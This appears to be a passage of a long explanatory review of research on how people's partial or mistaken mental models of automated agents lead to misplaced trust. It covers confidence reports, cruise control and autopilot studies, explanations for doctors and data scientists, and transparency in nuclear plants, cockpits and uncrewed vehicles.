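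Suppose that 80 of 100 simulated drives reach the goal in 40 moves and score 60, while the other 20 end in a crater after 10 moves and score −110. Averaged over all 100 drives, the scores above the standard come to 0.8 × 60 = 48, and the shortfall below it comes to 0.2 × 110 = 22. The ratio is about 2.2, so the gains outweigh the losses. If a crater took away 300 points instead of 100, the ratio would fall to about 0.8, although the robot would still reach the goal 80% of the time. The ratio therefore depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. The program turned the ratio into a short message saying, for example, that the robot had "good" or "very bad" confidence in reaching the goal.

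A user can use such a message without reading any rules. Conlon and colleagues tested this kind of message with 155 people online. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abandon the task. They could see only the part of the map that the robot had explored, so the message also gave them some information about dangers further on. They failed significantly less often when the robot gave a calculated report than when it gave none.

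Participants' stated trust in the robot rose only slightly, and the increases were not significant. Their trust depended much more on how well the robot drove.

People abandoned more tasks when the robot gave a report, so successes didn't necessarily rise as much as failures fell. Giving up made sense if the robot was going to fail anyway, because participants lost 3 of their 5 bonus points for abandoning a task and all 5 for failing it. Conlon and colleagues also gave some participants reports chosen at random, but left this group out when they tested whether reports reduced failures. The main comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the reports being accurate and how much from any reminder that the robot might fail.

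An earlier study, which Israelsen and colleagues summarise, tested reports on the doughnut truck. The 255 participants saw maps of delivery problems and decided whether to approve or cancel each trip. They earned money for successful deliveries, but paid a large penalty if the gang caught the truck and a small one if they cancelled. People who saw reports on both the expected outcome and the solver's quality performed significantly better than the other groups, and said they trusted the truck slightly more.

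These results are among the more encouraging in this field for calibrated trust, because people made better decisions without simply trusting the agent more. But the agents in both studies faced hard versions of situations their engineers had planned for. The robot's simulations, for example, included debris and craters like the ones it would meet. The studies show that reports can help people recognise a difficult task, but leave open whether they help with an unfamiliar one.

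An agent can also be confident and wrong. To check for this, Israelsen and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with what happens, using the Brier score. This is the average of (predicted probability − result)², where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If an agent predicts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds in eight, its Brier score is 0.16. If it succeeds in only three, the score is 0.46, which is worse. The score measures how accurate the predictions are, not how well the agent performs, so an agent that always fails and always predicts certain failure gets a perfect 0. The score also depends on the conditions in which the engineers collected the data.

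Reports of this kind would not necessarily protect the convoy with the jammed sensors. If the vehicle simulated its trip from an estimate of 0.1, most simulated trips would go well, and it would report good confidence. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the agent's perception for granted and that an agent can detect only what its designers built it to look for. Model and data validity is the score most likely to help, because it compares what the agent observes with what its model predicted. That score could fall when the sensors went silent, but only if the model included how often they should report. Otherwise, it would begin to fall only when something unlikely happened, such as the pursuer appearing on a road the vehicle had judged clear.

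## How does partial or mistaken understanding lead to misplaced trust?

A supervisor who knew all three of the escort vehicle's rules could still trust it wrongly when its sensors were jammed, because the rules don't cover the program that estimates the danger. Nearly all users have similar gaps in their understanding. Few drivers know how an automatic gearbox chooses a gear, and a nurse can send a robot to a ward without knowing how it plans the route. Most of these gaps do no harm, so Israelsen and Ahmed's warning about partial understanding raises the question of which gaps are harmful.

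### When a partial model is good enough

Around 2000, Degani and Heymann, two specialists in how people operate complex machines, developed a formal test of whether a user knows enough to use a machine with many modes, such as an autopilot. They wanted to prevent automation surprises, in which operators have difficulty telling what an automatic system is doing or what their own actions will lead to. The test requires descriptions of the machine, the user's tasks, the interface, and everything the user knows about the machine. It then checks whether the user could do all the tasks correctly and reliably with that knowledge.

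The description of the machine lists its states and the events that move it from one state to another. The user's model is a list of the same kind, usually a shorter one. An analyst also sorts the states into classes that the user has to tell apart. A pilot, for instance, may need to know whether the aircraft will level off, but not which equation is steering it. A program then starts both models together, feeds them the same events, and records every pair of states that can occur at the same time. For each pair, the user's model has to satisfy

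class of the state the user believes in = class of the machine's actual state

If a user's understanding of a machine doesn't match how it works, she will wrongly predict what it does. She must also know which actions the machine allows. Otherwise she may press a button that does nothing, or not know about one she needs.

In a hypothetical example, an autopilot is climbing to 10,000 feet. At 9,400 feet it switches from climb mode to capture mode, which follows a curve to level the aircraft off at the selected altitude. The display reads "climb" in both modes. If the pilot selects a higher altitude in climb mode, the aircraft levels off there instead. If she does this in capture mode, the autopilot leaves the curve and keeps climbing with no altitude to stop at. The pilot knows of only one climbing mode, in which the aircraft levels off at the altitude she selects.

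| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Climb begins with 10,000 feet selected | Will level off | Climb mode, will level off |
| Aircraft passes 9,400 feet | Will level off | Capture mode, will level off |
| Pilot selects 11,000 feet | Will level off | Climbing without a target, won't level off |

The pilot misses a change of mode as the aircraft passes 9,400 feet, but her expectation is still right. She would not need to know that capture mode exists unless she used the altitude knob again. At 9,500 feet, she selects 11,000 feet, and the aircraft climbs through that altitude. Had she selected it at 9,300 feet, the aircraft would have levelled off at 11,000 feet. Neither her model nor the display distinguishes the two cases.

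Engineers could fix this by showing capture mode on the display and teaching pilots what the knob does in it. They could also change the autopilot so that a newly selected altitude always becomes the target. That change would make the pilot's model adequate, even though she would still know nothing about capture mode. A partial model is harmless if the states it lumps together require the same things of the user and will keep doing so whatever happens next. Meeting this standard is much easier than understanding exactly how an agent works.

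Degani and Heymann wrote that a computer could run the procedure on large and complex systems. But someone has to write down what the user knows, and real users forget parts of the manual or never read it. The analyst also has to choose the right classes. If the classes don't separate an empty road from dead sensors, a supervisor's model of the escort vehicle will pass the test even if it confuses the two. The test only finds mismatches, and doesn't measure how often they come up or what a user will conclude after months without one.

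### A missing branch

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Its sensors don't work in every situation, so the driver sometimes has to brake. Suppose one such system handles every moving car but doesn't respond to stationary ones. Of the 1,000 cars it approaches, 970 are moving and 30 are stationary, perhaps at the end of a traffic jam. A driver who doesn't know about this limit sees the system succeed 97% of the time.

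She may have to wait a while for the first failure. If each approach has a 3% chance of involving a stationary car, the chance of meeting none in 20 approaches is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The chance of meeting none in 50 is about 22%. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance of another success as

(successes + 1) ÷ (approaches + 2)

After 20 successes in a row, this gives her an estimate of 95%, and after 50 it gives 98%. Her estimate for the next stationary car is also 98%, although the system's true chance of success there is zero. None of the earlier approaches involved a stationary car, so they are no evidence of how the system deals with one.

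The system's failures should correct the driver's mistake, but they may not. Thirty failures in 1,000 approaches are just what she would expect if the system braked for every car but had a random fault 3% of the time. To rule out that explanation, she has to notice which cars it failed to brake for. A random fault would make it miss a given stationary car with a probability of 0.03, whereas the correct explanation, that it ignores stationary cars, makes a miss certain. One such failure therefore favours the correct explanation by 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33 to 1, and two by about 1,100 to 1. This is very strong evidence, but it helps only a driver who has thought of the correct explanation and remembers that the car wasn't moving.

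When evidence contradicts people's understanding of an agent, they often try to fit it into that understanding rather than look for a new explanation. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which users often did this with an agent that predicted when office workers would be available.

In an experiment published in 2013, Beggiato and Krems tested what happens when drivers start with different descriptions of the same cruise control. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description, another read an idealised version that left out the system's problems, and the third read a version that included problems that never occurred. Everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

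While driving, participants also worked on a visual task that had nothing to do with the road. Drivers who expect trouble should pause it, so the researchers used it to measure whether people saw a problem coming. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, reports these results:

| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the road |
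|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the visual task when a known problem was likely |
| Problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after they had met the problem once |
| False problems added | Rose steadily from a lower start | Drivers were already less alert on the second drive |

The drivers given the idealised description had an understanding of the cruise control that left out the situations it couldn't handle. The visual task shows that this gap affected their behaviour as well as what they said, because they carried on with the task in those situations until the cruise control failed.

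By the end, all three groups' mental models had moved towards that of the correctly informed group. The drivers given the idealised description now knew roughly what the others knew about an identical system, but their trust had fallen while everyone else's had risen. So a gap in a user's understanding can cause over-trust at the start and possibly under-trust once the gap is filled. Beggiato suggests that the more effort people need to correct their mental model, the less they trust the system.

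Drivers also forgot problems they had read about but not encountered. This did little harm when the problems were false, but they forgot real ones too. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed fifteen people who read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 km or three and a half hours, and did not decline afterwards. Meanwhile, limits they hadn't experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. Drivers therefore get the fewest reminders of rare limits, which are the ones they most need to remember.

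Drivers' beliefs about adaptive cruise control may matter more in an emergency than how much they trust it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust did not.

### Knowing why an agent fails

A description of an agent's limits can also include the reasons for them. Two simulator experiments at a German university tested this with a more capable car, which drove itself on the motorway and overtook other vehicles. In the first, about half of the 31 participants experienced a malfunction in which the car pulled over and stopped. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, then recovered to 5.74 after one more overtaking manoeuvre without problems.

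In the second experiment, which had 47 participants, the researchers told some people before they set off that large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could cause reflections and glare that confused the sensors. These people also experienced a malfunction during practice. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong. When a malfunction then occurred on the road, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the uninformed and from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed. The information had not made people significantly less trusting at the start.

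The researchers concluded that information given in advance can prevent the drop in trust. The results are consistent with that, but the two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's drop separately instead of comparing the two. The informed group received both an explanation and a practice run, so the difference could be due to either one.

It is also unclear whether steady trust was the right response. Drivers who already knew that glare could stop the car learned nothing new from one such stop, so they had little reason to change their minds. The uninformed drivers did learn something, and it was reasonable for their trust to fall. Their quick recovery is more worrying. Much like the driver who counts successes behind moving cars, they regained their trust after a few uneventful minutes, though nobody had told them what had gone wrong.

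In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, trust didn't recover when people discovered problems for themselves. This may be because the drivers ran into the same limits again on later drives, whereas the self-driving car malfunctioned once, stopped safely and then worked perfectly.

Explaining why an automated aid makes errors can lead people to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes a series of experiments in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this wasn't warranted.

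The explanation gives a reason for the aid's errors but not their frequency, so it could correct under-trust in a good aid and cause over-trust in a bad one. For example, one aid might mistake bushes for soldiers on 5% of slides and another on 40%. "Bushes can look like soldiers" would be equally true of both. Because it makes each mistake seem understandable, a student may forgive mistakes she should have counted. The informed drivers' steady trust could have a similar cause, since the experiment didn't include a car that malfunctioned too often to deserve that trust.

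The explanation about glare did describe a condition that a driver can look out for. If she sees a white lorry ahead in bright sun, she can pay more attention to the road. Explaining why errors happen is most useful for calibrating trust when it helps people recognise where errors are likely.

### The wrong cause

A user whose understanding is missing a branch doesn't know about some condition that affects the agent. A user can also know exactly what the agent did but be wrong about why, like the nurse who reads that the hospital robot stopped for a trolley when it had reacted to a reflection on the floor. Kulesza and colleagues studied how such mistakes arise, using an agent that recommended music.

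The agent first searched the records of 200,000 listeners for 15 whose taste resembled the participant's, and took 20 artists from their favourites. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The trees voted on whether the participant would like each song, based on features such as tempo, energy and key.

Kulesza and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fall short. It is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. They wrote four versions on paper and gave each to four or five of their 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science:

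- **Sound and complete:** real trees from the set of 100, all 15 similar listeners, and an overview of both stages
- **Sound but incomplete:** the same real trees, but only five of the listeners and no overview
- **Complete but unsound:** all the listeners and the overview, but a substitute tree with a single question in place of the real ones
- **In between:** one simplified tree, ten listeners and no overview.

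Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and said after each one why they thought the agent had chosen it. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. Three of the four best scores came from people who had the sound and complete version. People with the sound but incomplete version had some of the worst scores, although everything they had read was true.

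People who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them, looking at them for almost every song. They also expressed more than twice as many doubts and questions as the others. If they had the overview too, they looked at it about half as often as people who had the single-question tree. Goldstein and colleagues suspected a similar overload among people who saw how a price model worked.

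Every participant, whichever version they had, assumed at some point that the agent used information it didn't have. Some thought it considered the tone of the singer's voice. One person had read the full list of features several times and still asked whether the agent took the lyrics into account. Others gave one feature, such as loudness, as the only reason for a recommendation that depended on a combination of features.

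Bad song choices harmed nobody, but the same mistake could affect whether someone relies on an agent. A parent who thinks the agent considers lyrics might let it choose the music for a child's party, even though it can't check the lyrics. A long run of well-chosen songs wouldn't reveal her mistake, since songs with similar tempo and energy often suit the same occasion.

People were also poor at judging what was wrong with an explanation. Participants rated the accuracy and completeness of their explanation on 21-point scales, and the two ratings differed by only 1.5 points on average. Those given the complete but unsound version noticed a problem, and one couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. But they distrusted all of it, including the correct parts, and three of them gave it the lowest ratings in the study.

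These comparisons are only suggestive because each group had four or five people, and Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative. The finding about invented inputs is more solid because it applied to all 17 participants. It also suggests that a complete list of the inputs an agent uses may not be enough, because readers still have to notice what isn't on it.

Other explanations cover one decision at a time, and people tend to apply them too broadly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which non-experts drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases, or interpreted charts of important features in ways the designers hadn't intended. For example, a driver who learns that her car slowed for a cyclist may conclude that it always slows for cyclists, when it slowed for this one because he was wobbling.

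### Feeling sure

Gaps in a user's understanding are more dangerous when she believes it is complete, because she doesn't know to be careful. People tend to believe this about their understanding of mechanisms, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002, using a method described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta.

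One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, everyday language encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People may also think they understand how a system's parts interact because they can name them. It is also harder to tell whether one fully understands a mechanism than whether one knows a country's capital, because it is much less clear what full understanding would include.

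*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders who had to understand a program that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. The program combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Nobody could have followed all the trees, so participants saw a table of 16 borrowers with each fact coloured by its effect on the prediction.

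The effects were Shapley values, which divide the difference between the average prediction and a particular one among the facts that produced it. The average risk was 32%, and adding all of a borrower's effects to it gives exactly her predicted risk. If having three or more dependents lowered her risk by 7 percentage points, the cell was blue. But the same fact can have a different effect on another borrower, because the trees use facts in combination, and the table doesn't show how.

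Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people under the eye of a moderator and with 107 people working alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, with these average results:

| After this stage | Working alone | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
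| Taking a prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the program better. On the eight-question test, those working alone got 2.66 right and those with a moderator got 2.85, about one more than the 1.86 expected from guessing. They knew a little, but a rating of 4 was supposed to mean that they understood the relative importance of the facts. After seeing their results, people working alone rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanation.

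Comments from six participants who thought aloud show how the other mistakes contribute to the illusion. People looked for simple patterns they could remember. For example, when they noticed that self-employed borrowers in rural areas were high risk, they could miss that another fact, such as gender, also played a part. They then attributed the missed fact's effect to the facts they had noticed, and the resulting simple rule felt like understanding.

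Everyone in the study saw the explanations before the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions. Another limit is that the table was a post hoc explanation of a model that nobody could read. People who read a short decision tree predict its decisions much better, so their confidence would be better founded, at least for the decisions the tree covers.

People tend to trust what they feel they understand, as Silva and colleagues found with virtual assistants. A person who overestimates her understanding of an agent may therefore trust it too much, even if she has no particular false belief about it.

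Programs that explain things on request may lead people to overestimate their understanding even more. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that people overestimate their ability to explain something even more after discussing it with ChatGPT. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), an AI program put charts of another model's workings into words. Users felt they understood more, which the paper says may be due to overconfidence. The user of such a program sees only a fluent paragraph, which may be wrong because the chart misrepresents the model or because the program misreads the chart.

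### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people about an agent's limits before they use it is the simplest and best-tested way to fill a gap in their understanding. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, this made drivers watch the road at the right moments from the start, and it didn't reduce their trust in the long run. Trust eventually caught up even among drivers who had read about too many problems. These results give little support to manufacturers who fear that frank manuals will put customers off. Since drivers forget limits they don't experience, Beggiato also recommends periodic reminders on the car's display, but the experiments didn't include any.

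Chromik and colleagues tested several remedies for false confidence in one study. Writing an explanation lowered the confidence ratings of 48% of the people with a moderator but only 25% of those working alone, where the average fall was not significant. The people working alone also spent less time on the explanation, 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9. So asking users to explain an agent to themselves may work in a classroom but fail when they are trying to get through a screen quickly. Taking the test did not significantly lower confidence in either group, but seeing the correct answers did in both.

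This suggests that training for an agent's users should include predictions with feedback. The choice of cases would matter a great deal. If a driver practised only with moving cars, she would get every question right and become surer of her wrong model. Degani and Heymann's test could help choose the cases, because every mismatch it finds is one that the user's model gets wrong. Chromik and colleagues showed that feedback made people less confident, but they didn't test people again afterwards, so they couldn't show whether it helped them predict better. Still, 85% of those with a moderator and 69% of the others said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

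A change of wording can also reduce false confidence. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* found that people claim to understand less when a question makes clear that it is about the mechanism. An engineer who wants to know whether users understand an agent should therefore ask them how its parts produce a decision, not just whether they know how it works. Rewording the question takes little effort, but like the feedback, it corrects only people's estimates of their own understanding.

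Kulesza and colleagues' results suggest giving people complete explanations, at the risk of overwhelming them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested a way to reduce that risk. It compared summaries of a model's training data with detailed explanations, shown either all at once or step by step. People who could open the details step by step took in much more, and found it about as demanding as reading a summary. People who got everything at once did not consistently criticise the model better than those with summaries. Users nevertheless preferred the summaries, which they found more comfortable.

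Another approach is to include reasons to doubt the agent. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who judged whether a language model had solved a problem correctly. Seeing arguments both for and against the model's answer was the most helpful format for people who thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. People who couldn't solve it at all also did better with these arguments than with the answer alone. People who were unsure of their ability were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short account of where the answer had come from.

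Arguments against an answer give people something specific to check, which an account of how the program reached it may not. They could also help people catch a wrong cause. If the nurse's screen said that the robot might have stopped for the trolley or for the reflection beside it, she could move the trolley and see whether the robot drove on. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) similarly proposes pairing explanations so that one limits the mistakes people make with the other. It points out that people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they can't tell what it leaves out.

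## What changes in specialised fields and with expert users?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers, and some of their mistakes look like beginners' mistakes. Israelsen and Ahmed worried particularly about untrained users and expected that robot supervisors would generally not be computer scientists or roboticists. Better-trained users might therefore do better, depending on what they are trained in.

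### Knowing the field and knowing the algorithm

A user can be an expert in the agent's work, as a doctor is in medicine, or in the kind of program that runs the agent, as a data scientist is. Few people have both kinds of expertise, and each lets a user check different things.

Under its three-rule tree, the escort vehicle turns if the estimated chance of a pursuer ahead exceeds 0.3. An officer who has led convoys can judge whether 0.3 is too much risk to take with an important passenger. A programmer is more likely to ask whether a pursuer turns up in three out of ten cases when the estimate is 0.3, and how the estimate changes when no sensor reports arrive, but may not know how often pursuers jam sensors. To foresee that the vehicle will drive into an ambush when its sensors are jammed, someone has to know both how often jamming happens and how the estimate changes without sensor reports.

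Expertise in the field exposed the asthma rule, partly because the rule was about asthma and death rather than quantities that only a programmer would recognise. Israelsen and Ahmed similarly write that a model of chemical reactions, which adds a term for uncertainty to well-known equations, is interpretable only to experts. They also cite research arguing that complex tasks need people "at both ends" of an interpretable model, because someone has to make sense of complicated features.

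### Data scientists and their own tools

Data scientists build models for a living, so they should be the best at reading them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. One tool displayed a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients, while the other used Shapley values to explain a model that people can't read. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing values, to see whether the tools helped participants find them.

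The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound. This result seriously challenges Israelsen and Ahmed's argument, because one of the tools showed the actual model and the data scientists had far more technical training than most users. But they were using an unfamiliar tool on data they had not collected, so they were experts in algorithms but not in that particular case.

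A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had more encouraging results. Ten machine-learning practitioners used a tool that showed how strongly each piece of evidence counted for or against a model's conclusion. Most managed to answer questions with it, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each outcome is before considering the evidence). The paper recommends that every such tool come with a tutorial, even for experienced practitioners.

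The meaning of a chart can depend on the prior probability. Suppose a symptom is nine times as common among patients with a disease as among other patients. If half of all patients have the disease, the symptom raises the chance to 90%. If only 1 in 100 has it, the symptom raises the chance to about 8%. The bar on the chart would be equally long in both cases. In the second case, a practitioner who overlooked the prior would trust a diagnosis that is probably wrong, and she could make this mistake even if she knew how to train a model.

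Technical knowledge also affects what people read into an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reported hints from a case study that people familiar with computing differed from others in how understandable they found explanations and how much confidence they gained from them. Ehsan and colleagues later compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot only listed the numbers its program had assigned to each possible action.

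People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI tended to see the numbers as evidence of a logical system that they could analyse if necessary, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. Some of those without one thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't follow it. However, the researchers studied perceptions, not whether anyone depended on a robot that then failed.

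### Doctors and biased models

Unlike data scientists, doctors know the field but seldom the algorithm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep doctors from being misled by a bad model. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

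Each clinician saw some cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For some of the six, the model was systematically biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
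| Standard model, no explanation | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped modestly, but the study rules out a full recovery.

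A rough calculation shows why even a modest benefit could matter. If a model is biased for a share *p* of patients, and explanations accompany every prediction, clinicians break even when

4.4 × (1 − p) = 9.1 × p

which gives a *p* of about 33%. The corresponding figure without explanations is about 20%. If the measured differences were real, clinicians could therefore tolerate a worse model when they saw explanations, although they would still be better off without AI if it were biased for half of their patients.

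The clinicians had enough medical knowledge to reject the biased predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlighting marked irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any doctor knows that thin bones are not a sign of pneumonia. But a highlighted rib lies in front of the lung, so a clinician might reasonably assume that the model had detected something behind it. She would recognise the problem only if she knew that image models can pick up a patient's age from the skeleton and use it as a shortcut. Clinicians could read the asthma rule's strange claim in medical terms, but with these highlights they had to guess what the model had found in the picture.

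Highlighting also adds little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last improvement was not significant. The review rated only eight papers, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images highly for understandability and trust, but the survey did not test whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

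Explanations in words may work better for doctors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases. One group worked alone, and the others received a language model's diagnosis by itself, with competing diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. Physicians who saw the reasoning were about 12% more accurate than those who worked alone and about 7% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

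A physician can check a sentence such as "the fluid is on both sides, which suggests heart failure" against the image without knowing how the model works. The result therefore fits the idea that experts benefit from explanations they can check against what they already know. It isn't evidence that they benefit from seeing the decision procedure, because a model's written reasoning may not describe the calculation that produced its answer. The groups were also small, with 23 to 30 physicians in each.

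Some medical studies can't test for over-trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but the AI's advice was always correct. Anything that made clinicians more willing to agree would therefore have improved their accuracy, even an explanation they didn't read. Jabbour and colleagues' design is much more informative because it includes both good and bad models.

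### Control rooms and cockpits

Nuclear operators train for years on one plant, so they know both the process and much of the equipment that controls it. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in full-scale nuclear plant simulators. Skraaning and Jamieson use "transparency" to mean that operators can directly observe what automation is responsible for, what it can do, and what it is doing. This definition is broader than showing operators an algorithm, but it includes the conditions under which the automation acts.

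Two of their three experiments concerned automation of single components, such as a controller that regulates pressure or an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. The researchers displayed each device's activity next to the component it controlled, and added spoken and visual messages. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations from normal, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their sense of the overall situation improved only when the spoken messages explained both what had failed and why.

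In the remaining experiment, an automatic system took control of the whole plant and carried out a cold start-up. Some crews had extra screens that showed the system's completed, current and next steps. Other crews had to work these out from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The extra screens did not improve performance, awareness or workload, and crews who had them detected fewer deviations and checked less of the information about the plant.

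This is a rare test of expert users with something close to an autonomous agent, and it went badly. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews couldn't watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate screens distracted them. Something similar may have happened to people who priced apartments while looking at a model's workings, and to the expert Minecraft players who were slowed down by a visible procedure.

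This experiment is hard to compare directly with the more successful ones, however. They put the information next to the components, while this one put it on separate screens, so the layout may matter more than the type of automation. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios at the same time. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe what appears to be the same experiment, carried out in 2009, and note that its operators were unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled a whole plant. Even operators with decades of experience running a reactor may still be new to working with an agent that controls it.

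Hiding the automation can be far worse. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manual and the training for the new model, and pilots had no indication when it was active. Faulty sensors triggered it on both flights. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash, so the pilots on that flight would have been trying to counteract a system they didn't know existed.

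Flying skill could not make up for this gap. If the pilots in the first crash had known that MCAS acted on a reading of the aircraft's angle, they would have had a reason to suspect the sensor. The second crash suggests that knowing about a system is not always enough when pilots can't see what it is doing. But Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should display everything. Electronic stability control in cars saves many lives by silently correcting skids, and a driver who had to read about each correction would be worse off. Showing the procedure is most valuable when the user may have to take over.

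Professional users may also check an agent's decisions less when they can see more of how it makes them. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, airline pilots checked an automatic planner's choice of alternative airports for aircraft that couldn't land at their destination. Pilots verified the plans less when the planner was more transparent. The number of checks alone doesn't show whether the display already contained what they would have looked up, which would be a gain, or whether they had become complacent.

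### Uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers have tested transparency most often with tasks similar to the escort mission. Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked 30 students to direct several uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

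The researchers compared three displays. The first showed the agent's plans, the second added its reasons, and the third also showed its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. With the fuller displays, people accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Their trust also rose, although Skraaning and colleagues point out that this increase appeared only in particular parts of the data.

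The improvement in rejecting bad plans matters because explanations often fail to produce it. The study's design probably helped. The students knew things the agent didn't, so they could spot what was missing when they saw its reasons. The agent was also wrong often enough to keep them alert.

Later experiments with a more reliable aid had less success. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked students to choose the better of two vehicles for each mission, based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The aid was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a factor such as rain or miscalculated its effect. The fuller display showed the aid's calculation, so a student could see if it had left out rain that was on the map.

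In their first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised the acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%. Students did not reject wrong advice significantly more often, and if anything rejected it least often with the fuller display. The researchers then pooled six experiments from their laboratory. Across these, people with the fuller display decided more accurately and faster and trusted the aid more, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice and were more inclined to agree with the aid.

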